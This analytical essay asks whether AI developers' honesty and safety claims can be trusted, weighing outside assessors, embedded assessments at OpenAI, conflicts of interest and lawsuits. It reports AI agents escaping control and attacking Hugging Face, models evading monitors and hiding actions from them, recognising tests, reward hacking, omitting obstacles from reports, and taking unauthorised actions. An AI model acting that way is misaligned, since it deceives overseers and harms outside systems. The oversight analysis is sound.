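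The anecdotes could still protect a larger claim, because a company commits itself to less by publishing anecdotes than by publishing rates. Readers of the account could not tell how often models invented data, or whether the next model did so less often. OpenAI also seems to have been less forthcoming about real intrusions. According to Jackson, it apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

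### A Google test that OpenAI leads

Google DeepMind published a different kind of unfavourable result on 24 November, when it released a test called Humanity's First Exam. Each model answers the same easy questions, such as school arithmetic, many times, and gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

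OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon. When a model needed to be right only once across the repeated attempts, the top twelve all scored at least 99.3%, so most of their failures were on questions they could answer. Under the strict rule, which requires every attempt to be correct, a model with a 99% chance of answering correctly on each of ten independent attempts would get all ten right only about 90% of the time.

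Google had little reason to exaggerate a rival's score, so the result is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra answers easy questions consistently, though not that it is honest. The ranking also makes it less likely that Google designed the test to favour its own model.

The dates suggest that Google would have gained little by leaving out OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had released it only a week earlier, and readers of a public leaderboard would soon have noticed that it was missing. But Google could have avoided the comparison by delaying the exam, so publishing the results is some evidence of candour. Nothing about the timing suggests that an investigation pressured Google to publish.

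The result was also partly an advertisement for Google, since third place put it ahead of every developer on the leaderboard except OpenAI. Accepting third place could also help Google present itself as a fair judge, which would be valuable if a later Gemini model came first, and the dates do not rule out this possibility.

### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra in November as its most capable model for complex professional work. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company claimed that the model's documents "read less like AI" and that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a professional benchmark at a fraction of the cost. "Safety and alignment" was the sixth of seven sections in OpenAI's launch post, just before the prices.

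In the system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI admitted that the model omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A similar fault had helped keep GPT-6.1 off the market. Because the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, it does not show whether GPT-6.2 did better than GPT-6.1, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times, since GPT-6.1 could have been much worse than GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 only slightly worse. To check, a reader would need all three models' scores on the two evaluations that Jain mentioned, and the score that OpenAI required.

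OpenAI's situation had also changed. In September it could withdraw GPT-6.1 and keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. By mid-November it had gone two months without a new Astra model, Anthropic was about to go public, and OpenAI was trying to raise money. Withdrawing a second model would probably have cost more than withdrawing the first, so the September decision is limited evidence of what OpenAI would have done in November.

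The same staff, running the same tests just as sincerely, could also have missed more in November. As Mowshowitz noted, the card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had planned to correct GPT-6.1's faults with training that rewarded the right behaviour. That training may mainly improve behaviour in tests the model recognises, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

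OpenAI continued to publish unfavorable results after September. The card also disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and that OpenAI had responded by adjusting what the models refuse. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting this plainly. These admissions are better evidence about GPT-6.2 than the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 is, because they come from tests of the model that customers use.

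## Outside assessors chosen, paid or admitted by the developer

A developer that publishes bad news about its own model still decides which bad news to publish. An *outside assessor*, meaning a person or body other than the developer that tests a model or checks a claim about it, may find things the developer would have kept quiet. But the developer usually picks the assessor and decides what it may see, and sometimes also pays it or edits its report. European car makers had similar power over the companies that tested their cars for approval. The best measurement of how such power affects an assessor's honesty comes from pollution audits in western India.

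### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants that tested a different arrangement.

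They found that the ordinary system was "largely corrupted". Auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. For particulates (fine dust that harms the lungs), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The clustering of reports just below the limit was itself a clue, because honest readings would have fallen on both sides. One score just inside a limit, like the 49% that xAI reported for Grok 4.1 against its pass mark of 50%, proves little, but dozens of them would be hard to explain innocently.

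For about half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, a precaution called a *back-check*.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

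Auditors working under these rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions follow a bell curve, the average plant then polluted about as much as a plant at the 42nd percentile under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues concluded that better incentives for auditors can make regulation more effective.

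Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each one contributed. A calculation suggests why they work better together. Suppose an auditor charges $1,000, and an honest but unwelcome report cuts her chance of getting the same job next year from 90% to 40%. Honesty then costs her $500 on average. If back-checks catch one false report in five, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $2,500 before honesty pays. If auditors are assigned at random, her report doesn't affect her future work, so even a small penalty is enough.

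Honesty tests lack the agreed unit of measurement that the Gujarat auditors had. An AI developer also has less need for a corrupt assessor. If the developer controls which models, records and employees the assessor can see, the assessor may report truthfully and still miss a problem.

### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has used outside testers since the launch of GPT-4, and that outside groups tested GPT-5 for scheming and deception, among other things. But most outside assessors have worked through external interfaces before a model's release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Testers with this kind of access can see how a model answers their own questions, but not what the developer's tests found or what the model does when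 the developer's staff use it.

In an *embedded assessment*, outside staff work inside the company with access to non-public material. OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack. According to Mother Jones, three investigators had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output one investigator described as often wrong or overconfident.

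From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

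Assessors invited by a developer can evidently find real faults. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. Readers of the summary therefore know that the monitors had faults, but have little basis for judging how serious the worst ones were.

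On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". GovAI's paper, published nine days later, recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate disputes. It suggested starting with how a company monitors its own agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. In October, METR added that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees studying similar questions, Mother Jones later reported.

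### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. The dispute over their dismissal matters here because embedded assessors depend on employees willing to talk to them.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual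 property, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The full statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not specify the breach. The researchers wrote in a letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

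The statements alone cannot show whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for a serious leak or used a pretext to remove critics. OpenAI would deny using a pretext whether or not it had, and the researchers, who have reputations to protect, would probably deny wrongdoing either way. OpenAI says it generally keeps individual employment matters private, so its silence about the details is weak evidence against it. A neutral reviewer with access to the internal investigation would learn far more than outsiders can from either side's posts.

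The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. OpenAI strongly agreed with all three requests. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. He thought a more telling test would be how OpenAI responded to another request in the letter, to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations.

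Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three researchers. An employee who doesn't know what is allowed, and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders, will probably hold back more than the rules require. An assessor who later interviewed that employee would learn less and might not be able to tell.

### The four assessments of November

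On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. The agreements differ in subject and terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether the monitors would notice | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
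| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

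Apollo Research has the largest team for which details are public. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will work within OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints (versions saved during training), relevant training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo plans two public reports.

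METR will study a single run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and read records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged. According to Mowshowitz, METR had wanted a broader survey and had asked to analyse internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but have not yet agreed on its scope.

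Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the task most relevant to OpenAI's claims about honesty. It will examine the tests that OpenAI runs on trained models to detect deception. Claims such as the GPT-6.2 system card's sentence about omitted obstacles are based on tests of this kind. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December. They will see a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, with their unedited chains of thought. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, and they can run some of their own tests.

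Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will use its own software to find and correct unwanted behaviour during training. It intends to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might later sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's work may improve OpenAI's models without giving the public much reason to believe OpenAI's claims about them.

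### Who chooses the staff and the witnesses

OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team in advance, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Developers reasonably worry that assessors could carry secrets to a rival, and OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But a company with a veto can also exclude a good investigator it finds troublesome, and the investigator's colleagues will know this.

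OpenAI also has a list of employees with whom Apollo may speak freely. If somebody who is not on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who is not on the list therefore could not report a problem to Apollo without OpenAI finding out that she was talking to an assessor. OpenAI said the assessors may ask to speak to other employees, but this does not help someone who wants to stay anonymous.

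Apollo may also be unable to publish what it hears. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor stopped working for two weeks in August. Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally confirms it (an *attestation*, in the agreement's terms) or if Apollo finds the gap in the records. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though the engineer's information may stay unpublished.

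Transluce has a similar right. It can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, and will give it the unredacted report. This is a safeguard because committee members can compare the full findings with the published ones, but they sit on the board of the organisation whose claims are being assessed.

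### What a clean report would be worth

Two of these terms, the limits on access and on publication, determine how much a favourable report should reassure anyone. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a serious undisclosed problem. An assessor with wide access would find such a problem 80% of the time, and one with narrow access 20% of the time. Each publishes a report that mentions no serious problem.

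| Terms of the assessment | Reader's belief, after a clean report, that there is a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Wide access, free to publish | 8% |
| Wide access, developer can silently remove half of such findings | 20% |
| Narrow access, free to publish | 26% |
| Narrow access, developer can silently remove half of such findings | 28% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that silent redaction does more damage when the assessor has good access, because the developer has more to remove. They also show that a clean report based on narrow access provides little assurance, even if the assessor can publish everything. A developer that advertised such a report as an endorsement would be exaggerating, even if the assessor was honest.

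A developer gains much less from redacting a report if the assessor can disclose the redactions. In the summer exercise, readers could not tell a harmless summary from one that left out the worst finding. Apollo and Transluce can now say whether redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo reports that a redaction weakened its case on one of the four claims, readers can reasonably trust that claim less.

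The restriction on Transluce publishing results about internal models is harder to get around. It would have prevented Transluce from publishing results on GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withheld in September. The restriction therefore covers some of the models most likely to have serious problems. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, but it could do so by delaying publication instead of preventing it.

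Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour connected with training, so readers can use each one's report as a partial back-check on the other's. If one found a serious fault in a run that the other had described as clean, readers would want to know whether both had seen the same records. In Gujarat, disagreements were much easier to interpret because the back-checkers repeated the same measurement at the same plant.

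### How the terms compare with the pledge

Transluce states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This is better evidence than most outside criticism because Transluce knows the terms of its access and has good reason to avoid offending OpenAI. Employees can use Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and talk to colleagues without asking first. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors had access to Slack and that only two seemed to have permission to interview staff. She told NPR that such interviews "help you find your blind spots."

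Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that none of the four would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Mother Jones complained that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and gave each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so readers have reason to discount its criticism somewhat, as they do OpenAI's defence. The dismissed researchers also have an obvious grievance. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that before he left, he saw assessors haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they needed to, given what Altman had promised.

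OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to the tools and models most important for checking its safety claims. A gradual start is reasonable when outsiders are handling some of a company's most valuable secrets, but it does not explain why Altman promised more in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI could satisfy that agreement without giving anyone employee-like access.

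So far, OpenAI has delivered something useful but less than Altman pledged. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the first pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. It would cover more models and include information on how test results affect release decisions. If the second agreement removes the ban on reporting about internal models, or lets assessors speak to any employee in confidence, the first agreement will look more like a trial than a retreat from Altman's pledge.

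### Anthropic's own assessors

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI and faces the same questions. It was already planning to bring in METR to review several incidents involving its models, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. In three of these incidents, Claude models had started to hack outside systems during an evaluation. Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

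OpenAI's first agreement with METR did not cover incidents, so a review of them at Anthropic adds something, and the incidents are embarrassing. But Anthropic had already disclosed three of the hacks, so confirming those would mostly show whether Anthropic had described them fairly. METR would have to search the records itself to find out whether there were others. When METR reports, it will matter, as it does at OpenAI, whether the developer could choose the interviewees or remove findings, and whether METR could disclose either.

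METR's work for both companies affects its independence in opposite ways. An assessor with several large developers to study can more easily risk offending one of them. But there are only a few such developers, and each would notice how METR had treated the others. If METR lost access to one of them after publishing a harsh report, it would lose a large share of what it exists to study.

### A low score from a company with a tie to OpenAI

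An assessor can have a conflict of interest even if it never works inside a developer's offices. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells tools to protect them, publishes results for 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures the rate of *reward hacking*, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate among the four newest models on the tracker.

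| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |

Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, where Transluce can take its disputes. The committee oversees the safety of OpenAI's releases, so a good score for a new OpenAI model reflects well on the committee. That gives Kolter a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense, whether or not he plays a part in the scoring.

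Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its methods. Such a policy can keep someone with a tie to a developer out of decisions about that developer's results. But readers usually have to trust the company to enforce it, and a co-founder may influence his colleagues without attending a meeting. An employee who found an error that favoured OpenAI might hesitate to raise it even if nobody had asked her to be lenient.

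Some of the tracker's other results count against a general bias towards Gray Swan's partners. In its November competition, people tried to trick 24 models into breaking their rules. A model from one of those partners, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, did worst, breaking its rules in 11.4% of attempts. The tracker's change log also mentions a version of that model that carries the name of Gray Swan's product, Cygnet.

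This is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because the tie to OpenAI is through one of Gray Swan's founders. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was also the hardest to break in the same competition, at 0.3%. But the participants did not know which models they were attacking, and Gray Swan pays prizes for successful attacks, so they had no reason to try less hard against OpenAI's. The competition is good evidence that at least one OpenAI model resists such attacks well, though it does not measure reward hacking.

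The gap in reward hacking is also too wide for a few lenient scores to explain, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of scenarios could have a larger effect, because the figure is an average over only 25 of them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the model cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others, or that it cheated rarely in all of them. The difference would matter a great deal to someone whose work resembled the scenario with the 20% rate.

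Even a completely independent assessor might have measured the same low rate, because GPT-6.2 Astra may have recognised the scenarios as tests and cheated less in them than it does for customers.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. A third organisation with no tie to OpenAI could do a back-check, as in the Gujarat experiment, by running the same private scenarios on the same models and comparing its results with Gray Swan's. It would need to recheck only a few of the 20 models tested. If Gray Swan did not know in advance which ones would be chosen, it would have to test all 20 accurately.

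### Whether developers should pay

Transluce has accepted no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and temporary office space. Taking no fee removes the most obvious conflict, but Transluce still depends on OpenAI's goodwill. It hopes for broader access in 2027 and expects to embed more assessors with developers. OpenAI can refuse that access, and losing access could hurt an assessor as much as losing a fee.

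Relying on unpaid assessors also has drawbacks. Apollo's six people worked for four months, or two person-years in total. At $400,000 a year for a specialist, including overheads, that would cost $800,000. This is a large sum for a nonprofit, but OpenAI, with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, takes in that much roughly every eight minutes. If developers pay nothing, donors have to cover the salaries, and assessments will be only as thorough and frequent as donors can afford. Donors may also want the findings to support their own views about AI.

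The experiment in Gujarat suggests separating payment for an assessment from the choice of assessor. Auditors there earned a fixed rate for each audit from a common pool, and the plants had no say in who audited them. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue. An independent body would assign the assessors, set their fee before the work began and send a second team to repeat part of the assessment.

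Such a system would be harder to run for AI than for pollution. Few organisations can examine a large training run, and they have different skills. Assigning Goodfire to interview employees and Apollo to study a model's inner workings would waste the expertise of both. The independent body could instead choose at random from the two or three organisations qualified for each task. Developers would still need to vet the assessors' staff for security risks, but they could be required to give the body a reason for each rejection, so that it could check whether they were using security as a pretext to exclude critics.

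*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for comparing assessments with very different terms. They range from time-limited audits at the first level to continuous checks at the fourth, which should be reliable even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. A six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each access request belongs near the bottom of that scale. The level describes how much an assessor could have found, not how well the model did, so a model with a few published faults after a demanding audit may be a safer choice than one with none after a brief one.

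## Legal penalties for false claims about accuracy and safety

Courts and regulators can penalize a developer for a false claim, while an outside assessor can only report that the claim is false. The threat of a penalty makes a claim more credible if a developer with a dishonest model expects to lose more than it gains by exaggerating. If a false claim would earn $50 million and a regulator has a 5% chance of catching and punishing it, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion to deter the developer. Cases against large AI developers have barely begun, and the finished cases most relevant to accuracy figures involve much smaller companies.

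### A hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General, who investigated the company, said at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patients' data in real time. The Attorney General concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reported. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a court ruling on the claims.

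Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same as less than one in 100,000. A hospital could not tell from either phrase what the company had counted. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If one summary in 100,000 contained a severe hallucination, about 54 summaries would have had one. If the rate referred to statements and each summary contained 20, there could have been about 1,080 such summaries.

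Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of work. A hospital would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe error to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years' work for one person. Showing that an advertised rate is far too low is easier. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, someone who checked 3,000 summaries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe error. Finding one would be unlikely if the advertised rate were correct.

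Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes, but Pieces paid no fine. It signed an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the state, without admitting a violation. For five years, it must clearly disclose what any metric in its advertising means and how the metric is calculated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that the state can release it from the agreement after as little as one year.

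Because the settlement included no fine, it gave other companies little reason to fear exaggerating once. A second offence would be riskier, because under Texas law a breach of such an assurance is itself evidence that the company violated the consumer protection act. The disclosure duty may be more useful to buyers than a fine. If every developer had the same duty, each would have to state the denominator of any hallucination rate it advertised. Buyers would then know what to test to find out whether the figure was true.

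The state's account also warrants a little skepticism, because attorneys general in Texas are elected and benefit from announcing victories. Pieces complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.

### Evidence before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it, and it can treat an unsupported claim as deceptive without proving that it is false. If an advertisement says that tests prove something, the advertiser must already have those tests. Otherwise, how much evidence it needs depends on factors such as how much harm a false claim could do, what the evidence would cost, and what experts in the field consider adequate.

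A rule requiring developers to have good evidence for their claims suits credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after using them. A regulator may be unable to establish what a model "believes", but it can ask to see the developer's tests and judge whether they were good enough. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, whereas a ban on deliberate lies does nothing about a developer that sincerely calls its model honest because its tests missed the problem.

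The FTC applied the rule to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text. Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC said that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing if half the texts were written by people.

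According to the FTC, the tool's model had been trained or adjusted only to classify academic writing, although Workado said the training also included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The tool might have done much better on students' essays than on ordinary customers' text. An honesty score based on short factual questions can mislead buyers in the same way.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports that the August 2025 final order forbids Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of an order. The order, like the Texas settlement, is therefore better at deterring repeated exaggeration than at preventing it in the first place.

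It is still uncertain how much evidence a company would need to support a claim about a language model. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing and will probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. Anthropic bases some of its honesty claims on automated audits, and OpenAI bases some on internal simulations. Either company could argue that its tests are the best available, and a critic could reply that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The Workado case offers little help because it concerned an AI detector, and a tester who knows who wrote each text can mark a detector's answers right or wrong.

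### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In the opening paragraphs, it disputes the assurance that OpenAI ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight" (the state's summary, not a quotation from OpenAI). The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from the models in these tests, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

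The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks and "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". The case therefore partly concerns the models' honesty, but a ruling that OpenAI exaggerated its oversight would not show whether its published hallucination rates were accurate.

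The state makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended it to. The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. This claim could succeed even if every statement OpenAI made was true.

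IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, plus any profits the court finds OpenAI made through the misconduct. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The penalties would total $400,000, equal to four minutes of OpenAI's revenue, if the court found 80 violations by each of the two named defendants.

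But the total could be much larger if the court counts each time a misleading statement reached the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not settle whether the company overstated its oversight. NPR notes that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. No court has ruled on either question.

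The lawsuit has already given the public some information. The state says the figure of more than 80 exceeds the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI may have used a narrower definition in public, or may still have been investigating some of the cases. IBTimes UK also cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, readers would have been wrong to treat OpenAI's public list of incidents as complete.

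California says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the case went to trial and the court ordered the company to hand over its internal records, outsiders might learn what it knew when it gave its assurances, as they did in the case that led to the judgment against the tobacco companies.

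Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. This gives OpenAI's lawyers a stronger reason to advise against publishing similar faults in the future.

### Other cases and the federal inquiry

Four days before California's suit, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. The incidents it lists include a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* attributes that report, a tip about a homicide, to one of Anthropic's models.

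Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 deals more directly with accuracy. The state accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of falsely marketing ChatGPT as safe, and calls it "shockingly unreliable", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Sued by Florida AG Over Alleged Exploitation of ChatGPT Users*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists fraudulent misrepresentation among the grounds, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state is also suing Altman personally, so he could lose his own money if it wins. That risk may deter an executive more than a fine the company would hardly notice.

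The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was also examining the risks that Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget reported that the agency wanted marketing materials as well as records of security incidents, which suggests it was interested in what the companies had promised. But Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

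### Bans on false statements about safety

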